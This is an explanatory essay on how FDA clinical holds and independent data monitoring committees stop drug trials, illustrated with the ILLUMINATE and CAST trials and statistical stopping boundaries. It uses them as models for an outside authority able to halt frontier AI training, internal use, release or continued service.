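# Data monitoring committees and FDA clinical holds as models for the power to halt frontier AI

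## How drug trials are overseen and what a halt to frontier AI would be

A clinical trial tests a drug on people. Some trials have to stop early because the drug is harming patients, already clearly works, or clearly never will. In the United States, a data monitoring committee, a group of independent experts who see the results while the trial is running, can advise the company to stop. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that regulates medicines, can order it to stop. This order is called a clinical hold and lasts until the FDA lifts it.

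Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises a similar problem. If a company's work on such a model became too dangerous, who outside the company could stop it, what evidence would they need first, and who would decide that work could resume? Drug regulators and trial scientists have worked on similar questions since the 1960s. Under the system they developed, FDA can stop a trial but does not ordinarily see the evidence that the data monitoring committee reviews, and the committee cannot stop the trial.

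### One trial from filing to result

Suppose a company has developed a tablet to prevent second heart attacks. It has run small studies in Europe and now wants to test the tablet on 4,000 patients in American hospitals. Half will take the tablet, and the other half, the control group, will take a dummy pill that looks identical. The trial is randomised, meaning that patients are assigned to the two groups by chance, and double-blind, meaning that neither the patients nor their doctors know who is in which group. The endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug works, is death or another heart attack within three years.

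The company is the trial's sponsor, which means it initiates the trial and takes legal responsibility for it. Universities and government agencies can also be sponsors. Before anyone in the United States takes the drug, the sponsor must file an investigational new drug application, or IND, with its plan for the trial and what it knows from animals and earlier patients. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, contains the rules. New drugs generally go through three phases of testing, with 20 to 80 people in Phase 1, up to several hundred in Phase 2 and up to several thousand in Phase 3. This trial is in Phase 3.

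FDA then has thirty days to object. If it does nothing, the IND takes effect and the trial may go ahead. The exception is emergency research on patients who cannot consent, which FDA must authorise in writing. If FDA's objections are serious enough, it imposes a clinical hold, and no patient may receive the drug.

FDA's reviewers may also write to the sponsor about milder doubts, for example about the dose. Under the rules in eCFR, these letters are "solely advisory" and need no reply unless a hold order comes with them, so the sponsor always knows whether the agency is advising or ordering.

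The trial also needs the approval of an ethics board, which American rules call an institutional review board. The board asks whether the trial keeps risks to patients as low as it can, and whether those risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the knowledge to be gained. It keeps monitoring the trial after it starts, and may suspend or end its approval if researchers break its requirements or if the research has caused unexpected serious harm to patients, according to FDA's *Mandatory IRB Reporting*. It must then report its reasons to FDA. The board can stop work only at the hospitals it oversees. It also has limited information about the results, because it will generally see only figures that combine the two groups, according to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance document for sponsors.

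The hospitals now start enrolling patients. The doctors who run the trial there, called investigators, obtain each patient's consent, supervise the treatment and are responsible for the welfare of the patients in their care. An investigator can take a patient off the tablet, and any patient can leave. The sponsor must make an investigator who breaks the protocol comply with it or end that investigator's participation, but none of these actions stops the whole trial.

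Eighteen months in, 140 patients have died. People who have had one heart attack are at high risk, so some deaths were likely, and 140 might be about what the sponsor expected. The sponsor knows the total. So does the steering committee, which many sponsors appoint to manage a trial and which is made up of investigators, other experts and usually company staff. But there could have been 70 deaths in each group, or 95 among patients on the tablet and 45 among the rest, and studying the deaths one at a time can't show which. FDA points out that when a harm also occurs without the drug, only comparing rates between the groups can show the drug's part in it.

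A data monitoring committee reviews interim data, which are results compared between treatment groups while a trial is still running. The sponsor or the steering committee usually appoints its members. A charter, written before the first review, sets their procedure and their access to data. Generally, only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its tables see results by treatment group. FDA requires a committee only for some emergency research conducted without consent, but it strongly recommends one where patients are at risk of death or serious illness.

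If the split is 95 to 45 and the committee recommends a stop, the trial does not stop yet. In its 2024 draft, FDA says explicitly that the final decision belongs to the sponsor. Individual trials follow the same pattern with small variations. In *Rationale and design of EXPLORE*, the published plan for a trial in heart patients, the monitoring board may recommend stopping, but the trial's executive committee makes every final decision on changes to the study. In *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, the plan for a Dutch trial among teenagers with inflammatory bowel disease, the sponsor may decline the board's advice but must then send that advice to the ethics committee, with its reasons for not following it.

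American law also limits the sponsor's choice. The sponsor must investigate whether it has to report a recommendation about serious safety events to FDA. If it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused an unexpected rise in serious harm, it must report the finding. If it determines that the drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk, the rules in the eCFR require it to stop the trial as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after deciding that the trial should stop.

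Each of these duties has the same weakness: it depends on the sponsor's own conclusions. A sponsor that attributes the 95 and 45 deaths to chance would see no duty to report them or stop the trial. FDA recommends that sponsors tell it about every safety recommendation from a committee, whether or not the events count as serious, but does not require this.

If the finding does reach FDA and the agency imposes a clinical hold, the hospitals may not enrol new patients. Patients already on the tablet should stop taking it unless FDA specifically allows them to continue for their own safety. A partial hold stops only some of the work. The sponsor may not resume the halted work until FDA says it can. FDA can also take the more serious step of terminating the IND, usually after trying to settle the matter informally or through a hold.

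The sponsor can stop the trial without anyone's permission. It may withdraw its IND at any time, whether for safety or for lack of money, and must promptly give FDA its reasons only if they concern safety. If no one stops the trial, the last patients finish their three years, the statisticians reveal which patients took the tablet, and the sponsor compares the two groups. If the tablet worked, the sponsor applies to sell it. FDA's decision on that application is separate from its power to halt a trial.

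### Where the hold and the committee came from

The clinical hold grew out of a drug disaster. A 1938 law had given FDA its first chance to review the safety of new drugs before they went on sale, according to the agency's history of drug testing. The review was weak because a manufacturer could start selling a drug if FDA did not act within 60 days, according to an FDA article on the law's later reform. Experiments on patients had even less supervision. A manufacturer could send an unapproved drug to any doctor it considered a qualified expert if the label carried a warning, according to *The Drug Regulation Act*, a paper by the conservative Heritage Foundation that was critical of later regulation.

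Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. After reports of them came in, the drug's American manufacturer decided on its own to end the experimental distribution and withdraw its application to sell the drug.

Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments, which became law on 10 October 1962. They required manufacturers to prove that drugs worked as well as that they were safe, and they introduced what FDA's timeline calls "controls over clinical trials". The IND system grew out of those controls. FDA wrote its procedures for clinical holds into regulation in 1987. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* reports that several commenters on the proposal welcomed that step, while others objected to the grounds for a hold and to the way FDA would impose one. Congress put the clinical hold into statute in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization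 Act of 1997. Under the act, once a sponsor has answered every issue in the hold order and asked in writing for its removal, FDA must reply in writing within 30 days.

Research funders introduced data monitoring committees, and some trials had them by the early 1960s. The first formal proposal came in 1967, when outside advisers to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, recommended them to what was then the National Heart Institute in a paper that became known as the Greenberg Report. FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) explains that somebody had to look at the results during a trial to keep patients safe, but the people designing and running it might not be fully objective about bad news.

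For decades, data monitoring committees were used mostly in large government-funded trials of treatments for deadly conditions. Drug companies began using them more widely in the 1990s, partly because they were running more trials that measured deaths, and partly because they were working with government funders that often required one.

A clinical hold rests on a statute and detailed regulations, while monitoring committees rest largely on custom, funders' policies and nonbinding guidance. (FDA lists its 2006 guidance as final and issued a draft in 2024 to replace it.) An AI company could therefore set up something like a monitoring committee now, by contract, but a legislature would have to create anything like a clinical hold.

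### What a halt to frontier AI could stop

A model that leads the field one year may be ordinary the next, so which models count as frontier AI keeps changing. The stages of a model's life cycle are more stable, and a halt could apply to any of four activities.

The first is the training run, in which a developer's computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months until the model performs well. Stopping a run is technically simple. Developers save copies of the model as they go and can resume from the latest one, so the main drawbacks are delay and idle hardware.

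A company's staff often use a model well before customers see it, perhaps to write software or help with research on its successor. Halting this internal use would cut off employees and automated systems inside the company, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the halt had happened.

Most people probably think of a halt as preventing a model's public release. The developer releases a model by giving customers access to it on its own servers, or by publishing the weights so that anyone can run a copy. It can later end access through its servers, but it has no reliable way to recall copies of published weights.

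After a developer releases a model on its own servers, it keeps running the model for users, who come to depend on it. Halting this continued service means switching the model off for them. FDA faces a similar problem when it places a hold on a trial already under way and must decide whether patients already taking the drug may stay on it.

A halt to one of these activities can leave the others unaffected. A company that postpones a release may keep using the model in-house, and an order against new training runs doesn't stop the use of finished models. Anyone who proposes a halt therefore has to specify what it would stop, much as a clinical hold order has to identify the studies it covers.

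Halt authority is the power to stop a model's training, internal use, release or continued service after release, against its developer's wishes. A developer that pauses voluntarily is like a sponsor that withdraws its investigational new drug application (IND). The pause may be a good decision, but outsiders cannot require or extend it.

One possible rule is to halt AI development when it uses up a risk allowance, a fixed total of catastrophic risk that it is permitted to create over a period. A government might, for instance, accept a one per cent chance of catastrophe over ten years, add up the estimated risk of each training run or release, and call a halt once the total reached one per cent.

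Someone outside the companies would have to track how much of the total allowance had been used and have the power to stop the work. All developers would be drawing on the same allowance, so none could tell from its own work how much was left. The company whose next model would exceed the allowance would also have the strongest motive to dispute the estimate.

The same body would need to control the restart. Waiting does not undo risks that developers have already taken, so within the period, work could resume only if new evidence showed that the earlier estimates had been too high, or if the government raised the total. Because a developer has an interest in finding that the estimates were too high, the outside body would have to judge that evidence itself. It would judge it against resumption criteria, which are the conditions that someone must show have been met before halted work may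 restart.

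## How a monitoring committee recommends a stop

If the data monitoring committee in the heart-tablet trial finds 95 deaths among patients on the tablet and 45 among the rest, it must make a recommendation based on those figures while telling the sponsor only what the sponsor needs to know.

In September 2026, FDA's final guidance on data monitoring committees was still the 2006 version, although FDA had issued a new draft in 2024. The draft is the better guide to current practice because it takes account of changes since 2006, such as committees that oversee several trials of one drug. Recommendations from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025) match the draft on most points and go further on what should happen when a committee and a sponsor disagree.

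FDA's draft cites the second revision of ICH E6, the international guideline on good clinical practice. The guideline is now in its third revision, and in June 2026 ICH added an annex on trials that draw on a wider range of data sources, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*.

Research funders can be stricter than FDA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires a monitoring committee for multi-site trials that involve potential risk to participants, according to NINR, its nursing research institute. In November 2026, NIH proposed extending its general safety monitoring rules from clinical trials to all the clinical research it supports, according to CITI Program's *Draft Update to Data and Safety Monitoring Policy*.

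### The charter

Either the sponsor or the committee can draft the charter, and the other must agree to it. FDA wants it in place before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The charter covers the questions the committee will answer, when the committee will meet, what data it will see and which recommendations it may make. It also covers matters that could cause a dispute later, such as who may attend each part of a meeting and how many members must be present. There should be a procedure for removing members or disbanding the committee, and it should include telling FDA why.

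CTTI recommends that committees be free to hold unscheduled meetings and order extra analyses without notifying the sponsor or the investigators, because notice could reveal the committee's concerns. If the tablet trial's charter required the committee to ask the sponsor before holding an extra meeting, the sponsor would infer from a request after a bad month that something was wrong.

FDA and CTTI both say that a committee that has seen results by treatment group should not redesign the trial. If the tablet were failing to prevent deaths and heart attacks, but patients taking it happened to have had fewer strokes, the committee could make the failing trial look successful by making strokes the main outcome. In a large trial, a useless drug will often look good on some outcome by chance. The committee may still recommend changes that protect patients, such as a lower dose.

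FDA reports that charters have become longer and more detailed since 2006. CTTI asks for short, plain-language charters that leave the committee room to respond to unforeseen problems.

### From the report to the vote

Most members are experts in running trials or doctors who know the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician. For a trial with unusually high risks, the sponsor might add a medical ethicist. Apart from their fees for serving, members should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor.

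A separate statistician, who has no vote, prepares the committee's tables by combining the hospitals' records with the list of who is taking the tablet. FDA thinks this works best when the statistician is outside the sponsor and takes no part in discussions about changing the trial. The agency also wants the statistician to be very familiar with the trial's details, because an outsider may otherwise miss an odd result.

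Other experts, who don't know which treatment each patient received, may check whether each reported heart attack meets the trial's definition. The committee should leave this job to them because its members know which group is doing worse, which could sway them on a doubtful case. But CTTI allows a committee to look at records before the experts have finished checking them, which sacrifices some accuracy for speed.

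The statistician's report usually has two parts. The open part contains only combined figures, such as how many patients have enrolled or dropped out and how promptly hospitals send in their data. The closed part compares the groups. Labelling the groups A and B does not make the closed part safe to share, because FDA treats any figures broken down by group as unblinded.

The meeting is divided the same way. In the open session, the committee can question the sponsor, the steering committee and the investigators about how the trial is going. FDA staff may also attend. The sponsor can share relevant news from outside the trial, such as a safety problem with a similar drug.

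Everyone except the members and the statistician then leaves. In the closed session, the committee for the tablet trial sees that 95 patients died in the tablet group and 45 in the other. It might first check whether patients in the tablet group were older or sicker from the start, and whether the hospitals have sent equally complete records for both groups. It might then ask whether the extra deaths are concentrated among certain patients. If they are, excluding those patients could be enough, without stopping the whole trial.

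The members also need to see whether the drug is working. If it caused serious bleeding but prevented many heart attacks, they could not judge the bleeding without knowing about the heart attacks. FDA therefore recommends that committees see results on benefit even when their main concern is safety.

In *Decisions About Early Termination*, Morain, O'Rourke and colleagues give three general grounds for ending a trial early: harm, clear benefit, and futility, which means the trial is unlikely to achieve its scientific aim. Committees usually need less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. In some trials where the drug seems to be working, however, FDA says the committee may need a more precise estimate of the harm before weighing it against the benefit. Numerical limits set in advance guide the committee, but its members must still use judgement.

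The committee then decides what to recommend. FDA and CTTI leave the voting rule, such as a majority or a unanimous vote, to the charter, which should make clear which members can vote and how many make a quorum.

### What the committee tells the sponsor

Most reviews end with a recommendation to continue the trial as designed. The committee can also recommend continuing with changes, such as a lower dose, stricter rules on who may join, or a new warning in the consent form. If it can't yet tell whether a problem is real, it can recommend pausing enrolment, treatment or both until it knows more. It can also recommend ending the trial.

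When a data monitoring committee (DMC) wants no changes, its report may be a single sentence, such as FDA's model wording, "The DMC recommends that the trial continue as designed." The sponsor can't tell from this which group is doing better.

A recommendation to change or stop the trial has to reveal more. The sponsor of the tablet trial could hardly give up years of work without knowing why. FDA advises committees to give their reasons and the minimum data the sponsor needs to make a reasonable decision. But if the sponsor then decided to continue, some of its staff would be running a trial whose results they partly knew. To limit this problem, CTTI recommends sending the advice to a steering committee or a group of company leaders with authority to act on it, rather than to the people who run the trial day to day.

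FDA and CTTI differ slightly on how the committee and the sponsor should communicate. FDA sees value in a conversation as well as a written recommendation, so that the sponsor can ask questions. CTTI suggests that the sponsor send written comments instead of having the committee brief it in person. A conversation makes misunderstandings less likely, but a committee member could reveal more than intended when answering a question.

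### Advice and binding power

A recommendation to stop has no legal force of its own. The committee cannot order the hospitals to take patients off the tablet. CTTI expects committees to contact regulators directly only in rare circumstances, through a process agreed with the sponsor. If FDA knows of a safety problem in another trial of the same drug, it may want to speak to the committee, but it would ask the sponsor to arrange the meeting.

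The sponsor may leave its final decision to a steering committee. FDA recognises in its 2006 guidance that many sponsors delegate some trial decisions this way.

A charter can contain rules that bind the committee, but not the sponsor. For example, it might require the members to recommend a stop once the difference in deaths between the trial's groups passed a certain limit, but the sponsor could still refuse. A binding stop requires someone with authority over the sponsor, such as FDA, which can impose a clinical hold.

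If the sponsor rejects the committee's recommendation, CTTI says the two should first try to settle their disagreement. If they fail, the sponsor should decide, then send its decision, its reasons and the committee's written recommendation to the regulators and ethics boards, which can reach their own view and act on it. The plan for the Dutch bowel-disease trial included a similar step, though only for the ethics committee.

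This procedure gives a committee without binding power a way to reach bodies that have it. But it can be slow, because CTTI asks the sponsor to report within "an appropriate time period" without specifying a number of days. Patients could keep taking the drug in the meantime.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the decision with the sponsor. It is legally responsible for the trial, and it may know about other studies of the drug that the committee has not seen. It also has the most money at stake.

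### The ILLUMINATE trial

In December 2006, the drug company Pfizer ended a trial of 15,067 patients about a day after the trial's monitoring committee advised it to. The trial, ILLUMINATE, tested whether torcetrapib, a drug that raised levels of HDL, or "good", cholesterol, also prevented heart attacks, strokes and deaths. About half the patients took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug that Pfizer sold as Lipitor, and the rest took atorvastatin without torcetrapib. Pfizer planned to follow them for an average of four and a half years, according to NEJM Clinician.

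DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006) describes how the committee reviewed deaths every month and a wider set of outcomes, including strokes and heart attacks, every quarter. At its review on 1 December, the committee found that 82 patients had died in the torcetrapib group and 51 in the other group, Pfizer told Pink Sheet (2006). Those deaths were about 1.1 per cent of the torcetrapib group and 0.7 per cent of the other.

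If torcetrapib had no effect on survival, chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, in about one in a hundred comparisons. A committee that checks the data every month has many opportunities to be misled by chance, so the death count alone might have left room for doubt. But *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that the committee also found more heart failure and other problems in the torcetrapib group, and concluded that the results could not come to favour the drug.

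Pfizer had not expected this. The company told Pink Sheet that the overall death rate was lower than it had expected, so the combined figures would have looked reassuring. The day before the review, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, had said publicly that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments in heart disease for decades. Philip Barter, who chaired the steering committee, said in the announcement from Pfizer (2006) that he and his colleagues had believed the study was "coming along as expected".

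In Berenson's account, the committee called on Friday evening to recommend a halt. Pfizer's chief scientist, John LaMattina, heard at seven on Saturday morning, and the company's senior leaders were on a conference call by eight. Less than three hours later they decided to stop the trial. That afternoon Pfizer began telling the trial's hospitals and clinics, about 100 on three continents, and shortly after nine in the evening it told the public.

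The FDA learned of the deaths at four o'clock that afternoon, according to DAIC, hours after Pfizer did. By Berenson's timings, Pfizer had already made its decision by then. The FDA, which could have ordered a halt, said it fully supported what Pfizer had done.

Accounts differ on when and how the recommendation reached Pfizer. Patient Care reported that it arrived late on Friday, while Pfizer said it was informed on Saturday. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reported that the steering committee passed the news to the company. The dates could differ because the message went through several people overnight. Even counting from Friday evening, Pfizer decided in well under a day.

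The committee had recommended ending only ILLUMINATE, but Pfizer ended every torcetrapib trial and abandoned the drug, in which it had invested nearly $1 billion. A committee with binding power over one trial could not have done that. The final analysis supported the decision, finding that patients on torcetrapib had a 58 per cent higher risk of death (95 per cent confidence interval, 14 to 119 per cent).

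ILLUMINATE shows that a sponsor can act on a committee's advice very quickly. But Pfizer had little to gain by continuing once the committee had concluded that the results could not improve, so the trial was not a hard test of whether sponsors will follow advice to stop. A sponsor has more reason to resist when the evidence is less clear and the drug might still succeed.

### Why a sponsor would follow the advice

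Neither FDA's draft nor CTTI's recommendations include a figure for how often sponsors reject or delay a committee's advice. The case for expecting sponsors to follow the advice depends on the pressures they face, which vary in strength.

One is the sponsor's duty to its patients. After the recommendation, the sponsor of the tablet trial could no longer honestly say that it did not know more patients were dying in one group. A sponsor should normally discuss changes with FDA first, but when it learns of an imminent danger to patients, FDA expects it to make the necessary changes as quickly as possible, without that discussion. The investigators might also take their patients off the drug if they learned of the danger.

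This pressure is much weaker when nobody is being harmed. If the committee recommends a stop because the drug clearly works, the sponsor may have good reasons to continue. FDA tells committees and sponsors to consider whether they have enough data on safety and on how long the benefit lasts. Continuing a trial that looks futile may do its patients little harm, and the sponsor may be more hopeful than the committee.

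When the concern is safety, the reporting rules put more pressure on the sponsor. FDA notes that a committee may need stronger evidence to recommend a stop than a sponsor needs to report a possible serious risk. So when a committee recommends stopping for harm, the sponsor will often have to report the evidence anyway. If the sponsor refused to stop, that evidence would give FDA grounds for a clinical hold. Investigators or sponsors must also make sure the ethics boards know about significant new information, which can include a committee's recommendation.

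A sponsor that delayed a report by disputing the cause of the harm would run a risk, because after the trial FDA may ask for the committee's meeting records and the data behind each interim analysis. A company that had ignored a warning might then have to explain itself to FDA while asking it to approve the drug.

If an AI company set up such a committee but had no similar duty to report to someone who can order a halt, it could refuse the committee's advice without further review.

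Committee members can also resign. If they all resigned together, no independent expert would be monitoring the trial, and under a charter of the kind FDA recommends, the agency would learn that they had left and why. But confidentiality agreements may prevent members from telling anyone else what they saw. The sponsor could also appoint replacements, who would need time to learn the trial. Threatening to resign is therefore probably more useful to a committee than resigning. Members can sometimes protest without leaving. In March 2021, the committee for AstraZeneca's American Covid-19 vaccine trial complained to the company and to US officials about the results the company had announced.

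A committee can make a trial more credible to patients and doctors, as CTTI points out. A sponsor known to have ignored its committee would lose much of that credibility, and might struggle to recruit patients or committee members for its next trial. The risk to its reputation only deters a sponsor if people would find out, and the recommendation is normally confidential while the trial continues.

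Stopping a trial also hurts some sponsors more than others. Pfizer had annual sales of about $50 billion, according to Berenson, and could survive the loss of torcetrapib. A small company with a single drug might have to close if it followed the same advice.

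## Stopping boundaries and the judgement they leave open

A chance run of deaths in a trial could lead a company to abandon its only drug, depriving patients of a treatment that might have helped them. To help distinguish real differences between the groups from chance, monitoring committees use stopping boundaries, which are numerical limits, set in advance, that interim data must cross before the committee would normally consider stopping the trial.

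Statisticians often express these limits as z-scores. A z-score is the difference between two groups divided by the difference that chance typically produces. When the groups are equally large and most patients survive, it is approximately the difference in deaths divided by the square root of total deaths. The heart-tablet trial had 95 deaths in one group and 45 in the other, so its z-score is 50 divided by the square root of 140, or about 4.2.

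If the tablet had no effect, chance would produce a z-score beyond 1.96, in either direction, 5 per cent of the time. Researchers who test their results once, at the end, conventionally call such a score statistically significant. A p-value restates the z-score as a probability, so a z-score of 1.96 corresponds to p = 0.05 and a z-score of 4.2 to about p = 0.00002.

### Why repeated looks mislead

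The 5 per cent figure holds only for a single test. If the tablet does nothing and the committee tests the results five times at equal intervals, declaring a difference whenever the z-score passes 1.96, it will reach a false conclusion in about 14 per cent of trials. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe published that result in 1969, according to SAS's *The SEQDESIGN Procedure*, the manual for a statistical program. *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lecture notes, gives the error as 8 per cent with two tests, 19 per cent with ten and 25 per cent with twenty. If the number of tests is unlimited, a false positive is certain.

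Five tests on five separate groups of patients would have a higher error rate, about 23 per cent. The rate for interim looks is lower because each look includes all the patients from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree.

Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, simulated a trial in which every patient had a 30 per cent chance of success under either treatment. When each group had 143 patients, treatment had succeeded for 45 in one group and 29 in the other, and the gap would have been significant on an unadjusted test (p = 0.042). By the end of the trial the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups were much larger and the p-value was 0.21.

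### Pocock, O'Brien-Fleming and Haybittle-Peto

The remedy is to demand a z-score above 1.96 at some or all of the looks, so that the total chance of a false positive stays near 5 per cent. Three well-known boundaries do this in different ways. With five equally spaced looks, they require these z-scores:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 | 4.562 | 3 |
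| 2 | 2.413 | 3.226 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.413 | 2.634 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.413 | 2.281 | 3 |
| 5 (final) | 2.413 | 2.040 | 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary makes early stopping fairly easy but raises the threshold for significance at the final analysis. A final z-score of 2.2 would be significant in a trial with no interim looks but is not significant under Pocock's boundary. The sponsor can compensate by enrolling more patients. In one example from the University of Washington notes, a trial that needs 165 patients per group without interim looks needs 195 with four looks and a Pocock-type boundary, but only 168 with an O'Brien-Fleming type. According to the notes, Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

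With five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming limit at each look is 4.562 divided by the square root of the look's number, so it falls from 4.562 at the first look to 2.04 at the fifth, close to the ordinary 1.96. The high early limits make a stop very unlikely when there are few events and hospital staff may still be learning the protocol. This pattern is sensible for claims that a drug works but less sensible for harm. If the tablet trial's figures came at the first of five looks, their z-score of 4.2 would fall short of the limit, despite 50 more deaths on the tablet than on the dummy pill.

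Haybittle-Peto is the simplest of the three, and a committee can use it whatever the timing of its meetings. It controls the overall error only approximately, according to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, but statisticians can correct this by making the final test slightly stricter. Its weakness is that the threshold drops suddenly at the final analysis. A z-score of 2.9 at the fourth look would not be enough to stop the trial, yet if the score then fell to 2.0 at the end, the trial would count as a success.

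### Spending alpha

The original methods of Pocock and of O'Brien and Fleming assume a fixed number of equally spaced interim reviews. In practice, committees meet when their members are available, and deaths occur at irregular intervals. In 1983 Lan and DeMets proposed a more flexible method, alpha spending, which divides a trial's total allowance for false positives (alpha) among the interim reviews.

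The amount available at each review depends on how much of the trial's information has come in, written as a fraction t. In a trial that counts deaths, t is the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end. A spending function gives the total alpha that the committee may have used by that point. The most popular one, for a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly declaring a benefit, is:

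α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(2.241/√t)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a z-score produced by chance alone falls below x, and 2.241 is the number that makes the total come to 0.025 when t reaches 1. Halfway through the trial, √t is 0.707, and 2.241 divided by 0.707 is about 3.17. Φ(3.17) is about 0.99924, and doubling that and subtracting it from 2 leaves about 0.0015. The same calculation at four equally spaced looks gives:

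| Information (t) | Total alpha spent | Newly spent at this look | z-score needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 4.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 2.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.0097 | 0.0081 | 2.36 |
| 1.00 | 0.0250 | 0.0153 | 2.01 |

At the first look, the required z-score is the one that chance alone would exceed with a probability of about 0.00001. At each later look, a computer finds the limit at which the probability of crossing for the first time equals the newly spent alpha. The resulting limits resemble O'Brien and Fleming's and leave about 60 per cent of the alpha for the final test.

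The committee can review the data at any point in the trial. The University of Washington notes give the example of a trial planned for 200 deaths, in which the committee meets after 58 deaths and again after 110. The stopping limits are 4.00 at the first meeting, 2.81 at the second and 1.97 at the end of the trial. If the second meeting had been a month late, the statistician would have recalculated its limit from the new death count.

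The method works only if the timing of looks doesn't depend on the results. A committee that called an extra meeting because a promising trend had almost reached the boundary would raise the chance of a false positive. An unscheduled meeting about a safety worry, which CTTI wants committees to be free to hold, doesn't raise that chance as long as the committee doesn't use it to declare a benefit.

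### Harm, benefit and advisory limits

Committees usually need less proof to stop for harm than for benefit because the two possible mistakes have different consequences. If a committee wrongly declares that a drug works, doctors may give it to patients for years. If it wrongly concludes that the drug is harmful, patients lose a treatment that might have helped them, which is serious, but nobody takes a dangerous drug as a result. Waiting for conclusive proof of harm also means that more patients in the trial die.

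FDA warns that repeated looks at the data also produce false alarms about harm, so committees often set a limit for stopping for harm. The committee for CHARM, a group of heart-failure trials that began in 1999, used a version of Haybittle-Peto. After the first 18 months, it required p < 0.001 to stop for fewer deaths on the drug, but only p < 0.01 to stop for more (Pocock, Wang and colleagues, 2005, *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Candesartan in Heart Failure Assessment*). The excess of deaths on torcetrapib in the ILLUMINATE trial has a p-value of about 0.007. Under CHARM's rules, that would have been enough to consider stopping for harm, but the same gap in the drug's favour would not have been enough to stop for benefit.

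Ciolino and colleagues advise committees generally not to treat even these limits as binding, and not to read them in isolation. A boundary normally covers one outcome and leaves out side effects, missing records and the results of other trials. Morain and colleagues also point out that health systems may not adopt a new programme just because its benefit has crossed a threshold for statistical significance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which sets out what trial reports should contain, uses the term "stopping guidelines".

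A committee can continue a trial after the results cross the boundary for benefit without raising the chance of a false positive, because the calculation has already counted that crossing. Stopping early for harm or apparent futility doesn't raise it either, but declaring a benefit before the results reach the boundary does.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. Patients with irregular beats were more likely to die, so most specialists expected the drugs to save lives. The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how the trial's monitoring committee reached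 its decisions.

CAST planned to enrol 4,400 patients. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) until they found one that suppressed at least 80 per cent of the irregular beats. The trial then randomly assigned the patient to continue on that drug or take a matching placebo. The main outcome was sudden death or resuscitated cardiac arrest caused by an irregular heartbeat.

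The CAST investigators were confident enough to propose testing only for benefit, with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. At its first meeting, in March 1987, the committee asked for a stricter 2.5 per cent and recommended a matching boundary for harm, which it called advisory because members did not want to be bound by it. CAST also used its own spending function, which made an early stop possible by releasing half of the alpha evenly as events accumulated and keeping the other half for the end.

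In September 1988 the committee finalised its plan and then saw its first results. The treatments were labelled Drug X and Drug Y because members had chosen not to know which was the real one, to stay objective. Three of 576 patients on X had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 on Y. These 22 events were about 5 per cent of the 425 expected. The z-score of 3.43 exceeded 3.22, which would have been the limit at that point.

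The committee made no recommendation. There were few events, and the trial was meant to study long-term use. According to the University of Washington notes, members decided that they would continue the trial regardless of which group was taking the placebo, so they had no need to ask which group it was. The notes call such masking ill-advised because members spend their time debating what they would do if the results favored the treatment and what they would do if the results favored the placebo, when only one of these is true.

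Hospitals had not yet reported every event, and their late reports weakened the evidence considerably. The complete count for that date was 10 events on X and 22 on Y, which gives a z-score of about 2.1, not enough to cross the limit. If the committee had stopped CAST in September, it would have had to explain why the evidence later became weaker.

The trend soon resumed. In January 1989 the trial's statistical centre told the sponsor that the results had become more extreme, and on 2 March the committee learned on a conference call that Y was the active treatment. (According to the University of Washington notes, members learned this at the next meeting.) The committee asked the statisticians to check the treatment codes and the hospitals to search for unreported events.

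When the committee met on 16 and 17 April, there had been 35 events among patients on the drugs and 13 among those on placebo. The sponsor had lowered its forecast of total events to 300, so these 48 were 16 per cent of the expected total. The z-score was 3.22, above the harm boundary of 2.97. The committee considered whether someone had mislabelled the pills, whether the two groups had differed from the start and whether the harm was confined to certain patients. None of these explained the result.

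An O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary would have required a z-score of about 5.5 at that point. If the committee had applied such a boundary to harm, the results would not have come close to crossing it.

Most of the events involved encainide and flecainide:

| Encainide and flecainide, April 1989 | Drug | Dummy pill |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deaths | 33 | 9 |
| All deaths | 56 | 22 |

The committee recommended dropping both drugs and told the sponsor the same day. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Sweden learned of the recommendation immediately afterwards. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

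There were too few events to judge moricizine, and the results slightly favoured it, so its trial continued as CAST-II. This time the committee allowed a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the drug was harmful, twice the chance it allowed of wrongly concluding that it was beneficial. The investigators also gave half of the patients a placebo during the first two weeks, a period CAST had used only to find a drug that worked.

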